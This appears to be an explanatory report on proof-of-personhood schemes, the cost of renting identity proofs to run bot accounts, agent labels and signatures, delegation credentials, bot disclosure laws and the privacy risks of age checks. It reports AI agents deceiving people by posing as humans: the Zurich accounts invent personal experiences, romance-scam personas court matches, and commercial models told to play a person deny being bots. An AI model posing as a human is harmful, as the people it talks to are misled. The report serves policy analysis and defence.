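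Whether an attacker would pay this depends on how much an account earns. Cambridge puts the price of 200 fake comments at a little over $10, or about 5 cents each. The earlier romance scam example assumed that each account held forty conversations, and that each conversation brought in an average of $2 a month and cost $1.10 a month to run the model. That leaves $36 a month per account before rent.

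| | One account per proof | Ten accounts per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per account | $25 | $2.50 |
| Rent for 10,000 accounts | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Spam: comments an account must post to cover its rent | 500 | 50 |
| Vote campaign: rent for 300 extra votes | $7,500 | $750 |
| Romance scam: monthly profit per account | $11 | $33.50 |

The spammer is the most likely to lose money. He does so if a site closes his accounts before each has posted 500 comments, and most moderators would notice the spam well before then. If one proof allowed ten accounts, they would have to notice before each account had posted 50.

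A vote campaign is harder to judge because votes vary widely in value. The nearly 18 million fake comments that an American regulator received in 2017 would have cost about $450 million if each had needed a separate rented proof, assuming that many people would rent theirs out. But $7,500 for 300 votes might be worth paying for a company trying to win a close online poll.

The romance scam remains viable in both columns. Scam operations already pay $70 to $100 for a stolen or bought identity, so a $25 proof would save them money if a dating app accepted it in place of those identity checks. An agent could also handle far more than forty conversations, which would lower the rent per conversation unless the app limited them. Some victims lose much more than $200. Reported losses in romance fraud complaints to the FBI averaged about $37,500 in 2024, so seven losses of that size would pay for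 all 10,000 accounts.

The real price could be well below $25. Idena's operators had at most about $14 per account in a typical round, and had to pay participants out of that. The same proof can also be used on more than one site. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, explains that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost from the popular ones before profiting from the rest. If an operator rented one person's proof to buyers on 50 sites for 50 cents each, he would still collect $25, but a buyer would pay only $5,000 for 10,000 accounts on one site.

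The length of the period matters as well. With monthly proofs, our attacker's $250,000 becomes $3 million over a year. If pseudonyms last forever, he pays once, but the site can ban each account for good, and the person who rented out her proof can never join that site herself. Losing access would deter people who use the site, but not people who have never heard of it.

### Three ways to make renting harder

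World has proposed checking the user's face again when she uses her credential. Her phone would compare the faces and send the site only the result. But World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, concedes that nobody can be certain the phone is running the right software or that the camera's picture is real. Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes a newer "human continuity" feature that checks whether the same person is present across sessions.

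A face check would make buying someone's phone much less useful, because the buyer would need the seller for every check. It wouldn't stop people from renting out their proof, as Idena's regular puzzles showed. Someone in Russia who looked into a camera for ten seconds a day would spend five minutes a month on it, worth about 18 cents at the median wage. The check would also be a nuisance for honest people whose agents work overnight, and it wouldn't protect a woman whose partner controls her phone, since he can make her look at it.

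A second idea is a token that keeps its owner anonymous unless someone uses it too often. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a dispenser that gives each user *n* single-use tokens and refills itself every period. The method for exposing an overuser is based on a straight line. Suppose Ana's identity number is 7, and her phone picks a secret multiplier of 3 for one token.

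1. When Ana spends the token, the site picks a number, 2, and her phone answers with 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. This doesn't reveal the 7, because 5 + 4 × 2 is also 13.
2. Someone spends the same token again. This time the site picks 5, and the answer is 7 + 3 × 5 = 22.
3. The answer rose by 9 when the site's number rose by 3, so the multiplier must be 3. Subtracting 3 × 2 from 13 leaves 7, and the site has Ana's identity number.

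In a real system the numbers are enormous, and the phone also has to prove that it calculated the answer correctly. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) presents a version whose tokens stay unlinkable even if future computers can break today's cryptography.

With tokens like these, a site can enforce a limit without needing the issuer to keep count. Ana also can't safely rent the same tokens to two buyers. Even one careless buyer could expose her by going over the limit, though a buyer who stays within it won't. A thief could expose a victim in the same way, and a phone might expose its owner by reusing old tokens after a backup is restored. Somebody also has to keep the list that connects the number 7 to Ana, and anonymous proofs were supposed to make that kind of record unnecessary.

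The third approach makes the seller risk something valuable. Durak, Marco and colleagues (2024) studied tokens that people can use anonymously but can't transfer. C4DT's *non/transferable anonymous tokens* explains that the owner can't sell such a token without giving the buyer a valuable secret, such as the key to her savings.

*No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) points out that a seller can get around this by keeping the secret and helping the buyer when he uses the token. The paper's design lets the buyer exploit that help to steal the secret without the seller noticing, which makes helping as dangerous as handing over the secret.

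This design is the most ingenious of the three, but it works only if the seller has something to lose and expects the buyer to take it. People with empty accounts have the least to lose and the most reason to rent out a proof for $25, and an operator who wants to rent from them again next month has a reason not to rob them. The design could also make theft and coercion worse, because a criminal who gets hold of a token might get the savings too. Anyone who wants an agent to use her tokens would have to trust it with the secret. Porcelli notes that neither this kind of token nor the kind that exposes overusers is a standard yet, and that his system would need new cryptography in the wallet to use either.

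Governments can also go after the dealers, who are fewer and easier to find than the people who rent out their proofs. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, though some kept operating from Russia with foreign numbers. A marketplace like RentAHuman could screen its listings, since even Mehta and Deshkumar's crude rules made only one mistake among 303 listings, though buyers would soon learn to word their requests more carefully.

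### When one account is enough

The cost of renting proofs protects a site best when an attacker needs thousands of accounts and earns little from each. Even if some people got around it, a limit of one account per person would make a spam run or a flood of fake comments far more expensive, without revealing anyone's name to the site.

A limit on accounts per person does much less when an operator needs only a few. The Zurich researchers used 34 accounts on r/changemyview. Renting a proof for each would have cost them $850, and readers would still have had no way to learn that the man describing his own assault was a language model. A valid proof shows that an account used up part of some person's allowance, but not whether that person is writing, has hired out the account, or knows it exists. Someone running a single persona like Elena doesn't need to rent a proof, because he can use his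 own.

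## Can AI agents be made to identify themselves?

A man who opens Elena's account with his own proof of personhood can then hand the account to an AI agent, and the proof will still be valid. Elena's matches could learn about the agent only from a mark on the agent itself. An agent label shows that an account or request is automated. A signed request lets a website check which operator's software is visiting. A delegation credential shows which person an agent acts for and what limits that person has set.

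| Mark | What it states | Who sees it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account label | Software runs this account | Anyone who looks at the profile | Who wrote a particular post, if a person also uses the account |
| Signed request | Someone with this operator's key sent the request | The website | Whether the operator is honest, and whom the agent serves |
| Delegation credential | This person let this agent do these things until this date | The service, and anyone it chooses to tell | Whether the agent's messages are true |

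### Labels on accounts

Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has put an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts. Help Net Security reports that Reddit notified accounts it had already identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. Developers who registered by the end of June could qualify for a bounty. Reddit also encourages people to keep separate accounts for their programs and themselves. The label covers a whole account, so on a shared account it would mislead readers whenever the owner wrote a post themselves.

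X attaches stricter conditions to its "automated" label. It bans automated likes, lets bots reply only to users who have engaged with them first, and requires bots to get its approval before posting AI-written replies. Even approved bots may not pose as humans.

On Bluesky, a smaller network, some operators label their own bots. The blog astral100 describes a clearly labelled bot called Amebo, which answered questions about a conference. Bluesky's moderators suspended it overnight on its first day and restored it only after its creator had set up a backup account. The same blog describes two undisclosed political bots that Bluesky had left alone. One blogger's anecdotes can't establish how common this is, but they illustrate a disincentive to label bots. An operator who labels a bot makes it easier to find and accepts restrictions that operators of hidden bots ignore.

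Meta now penalises people who don't label AI-generated content. In August, Instagram announced that it would demote AI-generated influencers without a clear label (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). Facebook went further on 2 December (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). When it detects realistic AI-generated visuals or audio that the creator hasn't labelled, it stops recommending the post. The creator can add the label to get the post recommended again, or ask for a review. Facebook restricts the whole profile if the creator repeatedly fails to label such content.

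That is a better incentive than X's, because an honest creator loses less by labelling than by staying silent. But Facebook's rule concerns pictures and sound, so it wouldn't affect an agent that writes to people under a stolen photograph of a real woman. X is testing a tool that tags posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*), but a tag doesn't establish who runs the account either.

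It is hard to measure how many operators comply with any of these rules. A platform can count its labelled bots, but it would also need to know how many unlabelled ones it had missed.

### How an agent signs a request

Programs that visit websites have long identified themselves with a line of text called a User-Agent, which anyone can copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, has a project called Web Bot Auth that would replace this text with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

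1. Helper creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website.
2. The assistant prepares its request to the forum. Its software signs the forum's domain name, the address of Helper's keys, the time and an expiry time.
3. The request carries three extra lines, containing the signature, a list of what it covers and Helper's address.
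4. The forum fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the forum logs the visit under Helper's address and applies its own rule for Helper, such as a limit of 100 pages an hour.

In the draft's example, the signature expires about three hours (11,111 seconds) after the agent creates it. Until then, someone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature on the same site, even with different text in the message body. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the text, but the draft makes both optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A social platform that wanted to know which agent had written a post would need to require both.

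A valid signature stops a stranger from impersonating Helper. It doesn't show who runs Helper or whether its agents are harmless, and a company with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. They also warn that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and programs have none.

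Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a companion file in which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of visits. But the signature and the file both go to the website, so the forum's readers would see neither unless the forum displayed a label based on them.

### How an agent shows whom it acts for

Helper's signature doesn't reveal which of its customers sent the assistant. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a credential that would identify the customer. It builds on the systems that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another. Suppose Ana wants an agent to sell her sofa on an online marketplace.

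1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, which gives her an ID token, a signed statement about who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to another person or agent. It lets the agent answer messages about the sofa and accept offers of $200 or more until Sunday night.
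4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace.
5. The marketplace checks that they are valid and belong together. It then allows the agent to do what Ana listed and refuses anything else.

Using a limited token protects Ana too. If she gave the agent her password instead, it could read her old messages or sell her bicycle. She could tell it not to, but a buyer might trick it into doing so anyway, whereas the marketplace can enforce the token's limits whatever the agent tries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the same arrangement, in which credentials carry the limits and services enforce them. It also describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

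Limits have to be precise for this to work. South and colleagues point out that a phrase like "sensitive data" can change meaning with context. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into exact rules, which the user then checks. The service could also ask the user to approve each risky step, but people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading.

Companies have already applied the idea to shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular purchase, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. Conversation is harder to limit, because a marketplace can check whether an offer is below $200, but a forum has no comparable way to enforce a rule against inventing a tragic past.

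Delegation credentials would help most with accountability. If MJ Rathbun had carried one, the matplotlib maintainer, or at least the site where the agent offered its code, would have had a way to reach the person responsible. South and colleagues also suggest that human-only spaces could admit agents linked to verified people, and that a personhood credential could supply the link. A forum could then treat Ana's agent as her representative and count them as one member. But Ana could still give an agent her password without telling the forum, and her account would look ordinary.

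### What the law requires

California passed the first American state law on undisclosed bots in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the bot's user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and aims to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

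These conditions exclude most of the worrying cases of undisclosed agents. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview weren't selling anything or seeking votes in an election, and neither was MJ Rathbun. A romance scammer who recommends an investment might be covered, but he is already committing fraud, which carries far heavier penalties.

According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law exempts platforms and defines a bot as an account where a person is responsible for almost none of the activity. An account would fall outside that definition if a worker wrote a good share of its messages. The law also does not let deceived people sue under it, although Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that they might try a claim under the state's unfair competition law. A bill to amend the law passed one house in June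 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

The European Union's rule is much broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers, those who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use, to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule applies regardless of intent or the subject of the conversation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly include bots on social networks. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting by the time it first interacts with someone. It must disclose that it is artificial again if anyone asks.

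A line in the terms of service doesn't satisfy the rule, and neither does a hidden marking that only software can read, so a Web Bot Auth signature alone would not be enough. Providers can skip disclosure when it is obvious that people are interacting with an AI, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, though the duties in the Act applied from August.

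The European rule still has gaps that matter for impersonation:

- **Models.** Article 50 covers finished AI systems, and the Commission only encourages the makers of underlying models to build in disclosure. As Gressel and colleagues found, commercial models told to play a person don't admit to being bots. A scammer who builds an agent on such a model becomes the provider who has to make it confess.
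- **Personal use.** Someone who posts a deepfake on social media for purely personal reasons has no duty under the Act to label it. That would cover many lonely catfish. The company that made the software must still add a machine-readable mark, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already on the market.
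- **Research.** Scientists who build a system solely to test whether people can recognise AI don't have to disclose it under Article 50. A European version of the Zurich experiment might qualify, although the rules of research ethics would still apply.
- **Platforms.** A social network that merely carries other people's AI content has no labelling duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages it to preserve labels that others have added.

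China requires more of platforms. Its measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users. Like Facebook's rule, the measures apply to content, regardless of who or what runs the account.

### When a person sends what AI wrote

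If the woman who sells furniture with a model's help reads each message before she sends it, the Commission's guidelines don't require disclosure. They exclude AI-written messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, as long as that person is the main party to the conversation. They also exclude automated translation. But a company isn't exempt just because an employee could have stepped in.

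That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because the recipient is still dealing with a person who has read the message and can answer for it. It also fits what Reddit does, which is to label automated accounts and let each community set its own rules for AI-written posts by people.

The word "properly" will be hard to enforce, because a platform can see that somebody pressed a button but not whether he read the message. The scam worker in the earlier cost example has 54 seconds for each message, which is enough to read a 20-word draft, so he could claim that he reviewed them all. The exclusion therefore protects honest users but also lets some scam operations claim that their accounts are human.

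### If deceivers won't label themselves

The people who most need to be identified will leave off any kind of mark. A scam compound, for example, won't label its fake profiles "automated". Supporters can reply that a rule requiring labels makes a missing one an offence in itself, so a platform that finds an unlabelled agent can remove it without having to prove a scam. Labels also separate harmless bots from suspicious accounts.

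The earlier example of a platform with 100 million accounts shows how much this second effect could matter. In that example, 5% of accounts are automated, and the detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. Now suppose that four-fifths of the bots are harmless and that they all adopt labels, so they no longer need investigating.

| Flagged accounts | Without labels | With labels |
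|---|---|---|
| Harmless bots | 3,600,000 | 0 |
| Deceptive bots | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| People flagged by mistake | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 5,450,000 | 1,850,000 |
| Share that are deceptive bots | 17% | 49% |
| Share that are people | 17% | 51% |

Moderators would have about two-thirds fewer accounts to examine, and nearly half of those left would be AI agents. So the reply is a good one, provided the platform has some other way to find suspects. But even with labels, just as many people would be challenged by mistake. Because people would make up just over half of the remaining suspects, a moderator used to removing flagged accounts on sight would do far more harm per removal than before.

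The benefit also depends on honest operators taking part. If moderators suspend bots like Amebo for no clear reason, operators of harmless bots will go back to hiding them.

### How people react to a label

A label is useful only if people behave differently when they see it. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots sold as much as skilled workers did when customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, but telling them at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%.

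Labels on written arguments seem to have much less effect. In a study released in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

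The two results may be compatible. A customer can hang up on a machine before hearing its pitch, while a reader can find an argument convincing whoever wrote it. A label would therefore probably do more damage to Elena, whose match wants a relationship with a person, than to a comment on r/changemyview. But some of the Zurich accounts relied on invented experience. A reader who learned that a program had written "as a Black man" would have good reason to discount the claim, and the study of policy messages didn't test how labels affect such claims.

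Partial labelling can also mislead. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people judge the remaining false headlines to be more accurate. If account labels have the same effect, a well-run labelling scheme would make an unlabelled agent look more human. The researchers removed the effect by also marking some true headlines as verified. A social platform could do the equivalent by marking accounts run by people, but it would again face the difficulties of proving who is human.

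### When people posed as machines

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion about crustaceans, and screenshots spread around the world. People had a reason to pose as agents there, because a manifesto against humanity attracts more attention if an AI seems to have written it.

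*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how little Moltbook did to keep people out. Security researchers found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

Li used timing to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent should therefore post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps prompting it. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

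Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted at least five times, as this measure requires. Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as influenced by humans, and left the rest undecided. None of the six famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a test, because Moltbook had reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the usual share. This supports the idea that their owners were paying close attention. It doesn't prove that the owners wrote the posts, since an owner could reconnect an agent and then leave it alone. Anyone who knows about the method could also use a timer to make human posts look automated or automated posts look human.

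Even a perfectly regular agent depends on its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also reports that people bypassed Moltbook's check for agents and used the site for mass spam.

That check also wrongly rejected an AI. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows an account called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing a test meant to show that it was an AI.

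A better test might have let eudaemon_0 through, but it couldn't have kept people out. Someone posing as a machine can have a model answer the challenge and then write the posts himself. Similarly, an agent's operator can pass a liveness check on camera and then let the agent continue posting.

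## Could these schemes still be used to trace people or shut them out?

An operator who passes a selfie check for his agent gives the platform a video of his face. So do honest users, who are far more numerous. Whether someone can later trace these users depends on who keeps the videos, what other data their browsers sent, and who can order a company to hand it all over.

Age checks are the largest trial of this so far. Since 2022, 25 American states, together home to more than 40% of the country's population, have passed laws requiring certain websites to check visitors' ages before showing them content "harmful to minors". These sites need only one fact about each visitor, as they would with a proof of personhood, but the companies that provide it often collect much more.

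### One visitor's age check

In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) analyzed the code that Yoti, a British age-check provider, runs in visitors' browsers. Suppose Ana visits a site that uses Yoti.

1. The site sends her to a Yoti page. Her browser contacts two outside services to look up her internet address and rough location, and both can tell that the request came from Yoti.
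2. If she chooses a selfie, Yoti receives the photo and details of her device, such as its memory, processor and operating system. Together with her internet address, these are probably enough to recognise the device again.
3. If she photographs her driving licence instead, Yoti reads the text and checks it with an association of state licensing agencies or, in some cases, a data broker.
4. If she uses a credit card, her bank sees a request from "Yoti Ltd". In the researchers' test, the payment company Stripe also received the name of the site she wanted to visit. Yoti has since told the researchers that it fixed this, according to Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, their summary of the work.
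5. Yoti reports the result to the site. It keeps the session number, method, result and time for up to six months, and the site may keep them for longer.

Yoti says it deletes the data from most kinds of check as soon as the check is complete, but it keeps photos from unfinished document checks for 25 hours. If a site asks for a manual review, Yoti may process the data for up to 28 days and send it to staff in India. Yoti also says authorities may compel it to share data or keep it for longer. Its deletion policy therefore protects Ana better against someone who hacks Yoti later than against a government that orders it to start keeping records.

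A few companies handle most of these checks. Minocha and colleagues loaded the front pages of about 780,000 popular websites as visitors from three states would see them. They found outside age-check providers on about 1,600 sites in Georgia and a similar number in Texas, which both require checks, and on 619 in New York, which didn't. Yoti served more than 60% of the sites with checks in Georgia and Texas.

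In Georgia, 915 of the 991 sites that use Yoti appear to belong to two operators, so far fewer than a thousand publishers probably chose it. But Yoti can see Ana arrive from any of these sites, no matter who owns them.

### The case for checking ages

The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in 2025. The majority considered the checks a modest burden on adults and argued that the companies involved "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". Minocha and colleagues reply that a bartender who looks at a licence doesn't copy everyone's details and share them with other companies. Their argument is stronger, given what they found in Yoti's code.

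The majority also assumed that age checks work. Minocha and colleagues detected them on only about 14% of the sites in Georgia and Texas that label themselves as adult. This is an underestimate, because a manual review of 200 labelled sites found 48 with age checks, and the software had detected only 32 of those. If it missed a third of them everywhere, the true share would be about 21%, which still leaves a teenager plenty of sites without one. The researchers also got through Yoti's selfie check by replacing the camera's picture with another one.

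An age check can be worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined 16-year-old. A nine-year-old who follows a link by accident will probably turn back when a site asks to see their face or a document. TechRepublic's *EU Declares New Digital Age Verification App Ready for Deployment* reports that an EU official defended the EU's app as a barrier against this kind of accidental exposure, but conceded that people could get around it with a VPN.

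The European Commission (2026) also argues that children need protection from bullying, addictive design and adults who groom them. The app's first version does little against grooming because it proves only that someone is over 18, and an adult posing as a 13-year-old can decline to prove that.

European officials want to use age checks much more widely. The EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and check ages with its age-verification app, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) describes a proposed law, the EU KIDS Act, that would extend checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services. If that happens, many adults, including those who depend on a pseudonym, may have to pass a check before they can post.

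### The documents Discord's users sent

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of a customer service contractor. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the breach may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have obtained names, usernames, email addresses and IP addresses, which, combined with the ID photos, could link a pseudonymous account to a passport.

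The size of the breach is disputed. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. That would be about 30 photos for each of the 70,000 users Discord says were affected, so the two accounts can't both be right. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reports that the contractor, 5CA, denied that hackers had breached its systems or that it handled IDs for Discord.

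People who appeal a mistaken age check have to send evidence, and a human reviewer needs time to look at it. So a company that deletes documents immediately in its ordinary checks can still accumulate them in its appeals queue.

Discord had more trouble in February 2026, after a short trial with the identity company Persona. Researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. The files listed 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of faces with watchlists. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, as saying that the files contained only code already on users' devices. Song added that clients choose which checks to use, and that an age check doesn't need all 269.

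Song said Persona deleted the data immediately after each verification, but according to an archived Discord help page for British users, Persona would store it for up to seven days. A user who sends a passport photo cannot find out which is true.

### Europe's anonymous app

The Commission's app is meant to avoid this problem. A user sets it up with a passport or identity card, and it then proves to websites that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. The app has been ready for countries to adapt since 15 April 2026 (European Commission, *The EU approach to age verification*). Two weeks after that date, the Commission urged them to make it available by the end of the year (European Commission, *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026).

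Users' anonymity depends on which version of the design they get, although the Commission promises that the design "guarantees full anonymity". In the preferred version, the phone creates a zero-knowledge proof, which the provider never sees. In the simpler version, a provider that kept copies of the proofs it issued could work with a website to identify the user who presented a particular proof.

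Techdirt's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* reports that the zero-knowledge features were on only in a closed demonstration build, not in the version for ordinary users. Only a promise would stop a provider and a website from working together to identify those users. A year earlier, the security researcher Steve Bellovin had argued that private age checks are possible in theory but not in practice (Techdirt, *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality*, 2025). The app's first months support his worry about deployment, though they don't prove that nobody can ever deploy the missing features.

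The broader EU identity wallet, which the Clear Human Web needs, is late. Only three of the 27 member states had launched one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official says that practically no country will meet the 24 December deadline. The Commission is still working on the certification rules. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups fear the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, so a delay would be useful if it allowed time to fix the safeguards.

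### Who can look up the name?

China has a national scheme that also hides names from platforms. Its rules for a "network number" and a matching digital certificate took effect on 15 July 2025. A person gives a government app her identity document and a scan of her face, and receives the number, a string of letters and digits. When she registers on a social platform that accepts it, the platform checks the number with the government's service and by default receives only confirmation that she passed.

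China's new scheme has an advantage over the Korean system, in which many companies held the information that hackers later stole. Chinese platforms already had to collect users' identities, so the new scheme can reduce the number of copies of that data. But the government's service can match each number to a person. If the police want to know who wrote a post, they can get the number from the platform and look up the name.

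Chinese police could already demand names from platforms. The network number adds a central service that can see where a person has used her identity, without asking each company. Use is voluntary, but Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, in 2024 compared the draft to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity.

With blind-signed tokens, the same police request would fail, even with a court order, because neither the issuer nor the platform has a record that links the post to a person.

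The police might still find her through her internet address, as they could in South Korea. Porcelli accepts that his tokens don't hide addresses and that only Tor removes this leak in his design.

The table applies the earlier test for mass surveillance to the main schemes. It leaves out internet addresses, which can undermine any of them.

| Scheme | Who can connect an account to a name? | Who can connect accounts across sites? | Whose records exist? | Mass surveillance? |
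|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's former real-name law | The site | Anyone who combines the sites' records | Everyone who posted | Yes |
| China's network number | The state | The state | Everyone who enrols | Yes |
| Meta's paid badge | Meta | Nobody outside Meta, from the badge alone | Subscribers | No, while it is optional |
| Age check with a document | The provider, with the site's help | The provider | Everyone who shows a document | Yes, if the provider keeps the records |
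| EU age app without zero-knowledge proofs | The provider and site together, if the provider kept the name | The provider and sites together | Everyone who uses the app | Yes, if they keep and compare records |
| Tinder's Face Check | Nobody, from the face alone | Match Group, among its own services | Every user where it is compulsory | Yes, if Match Group compares the faces |
| Challenges on Reddit and X | Nobody, from a passkey or hand wave | Nobody, if behavioural data stays on one site | Everyone's behaviour, but only suspects' checks | No, on that condition |
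| World ID with an Orb | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone's iris code, in shares with no link to accounts | No |
| Clear Human Web | Nobody | Nobody | Who collects tokens, but not where they go | No |
| PACT | Nobody | Nobody | The Anchors' existing customer records | No |
| Agent labels and signed requests | Whoever knows the operator | Sites that compare the operator's signatures | Operators of declared agents | No |
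| Delegation credentials | The identity provider and services that see the person's ID token | The same parties | People who delegate to agents | No, unless everyone has to use them |

For several schemes, the answer depends on what a company does with data it already has. Even when a check is private, a site can still identify people by asking for a phone number on the next page. A "no" for World ID covers only what happens after enrolment, and regulators found most of the problems in enrolment itself.

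### Orders against World

Data protection authorities, courts and governments have acted against World in many countries. These are some of the main cases and how they developed up to the end of 2025.

| Place and date | Action | Grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Stop collecting data and block what World had | Poor information, children's data, difficulty withdrawing consent | The three-month order ended, but World agreed to stay out until the end of 2024 or a Bavarian decision |
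| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Stop scanning faces and irises | Excessive collection and storage for up to ten years | The order had no end date |
| South Korea, September 2024 | Fines of about 1.1 billion won and orders to correct practices | Inadequate notice about iris data and its transfer abroad | World could continue if it made the corrections |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | Provide proper deletion and erase some earlier records | No sufficient legal basis for some of the data | World appealed |
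| Brazil, January 2025 | Stop paying people for iris scans | Payment could undermine free consent | The regulator rejected World's appeal and threatened daily fines |
| Kenya, May 2025 | High Court order to delete biometric data within seven days | No proper impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment | The order also barred further processing without a proper assessment |
| Indonesia, May 2025 | Suspension | Suspected breaches of registration rules | The government began an investigation |
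| Philippines, October 2025 | Stop processing personal data | Payment for consent and poor information | The order had no end date |

Most of these objections would remain even if World's cryptography were perfect. A woman who needs money may accept an iris scan she would otherwise refuse, and a zero-knowledge proof can't show that she consented freely. A regulator can reasonably stop the payments without banning proofs of personhood, as Brazil's did.

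The Bavarian order exposes a harder conflict between letting people delete their data and stopping them from enrolling twice. If World deletes every trace of Ana's iris, it can't recognise her when she comes back, but if it keeps enough to recognise her, she can't completely withdraw. Splitting the iris code among several organisations doesn't resolve this.

### Unmasking one account

A government may want to identify one person without keeping a register of everybody. On 19 July 2026, the government of Victoria, Australia, proposed "demasking orders", which would let a civil tribunal force social media companies to identify anonymous users accused of online vilification (Premier of Victoria, *Big Tech Must Prevent Hate And Keep Kids Safe*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* that the power would also cover AI platforms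 and would be the first of its kind for an Australian state.

Victims of online abuse have a good reason to want abusers to be traceable, because they can't sue someone they can't name. Dana Mckay, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Victoria’s proposed new laws can help minimise anonymous online hate*, points out that victims have had to rely on the platform to intervene, and that the abuser has usually faced a short ban at most.

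The government was still drafting the proposed law in July, and AAP reported that the opposition doubted it would appear before the state election in November. In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced law empowering Civil and Administrative Tribunal to issue demasking orders* (2026) still listed it as under deliberation and recorded no step after the announcement.

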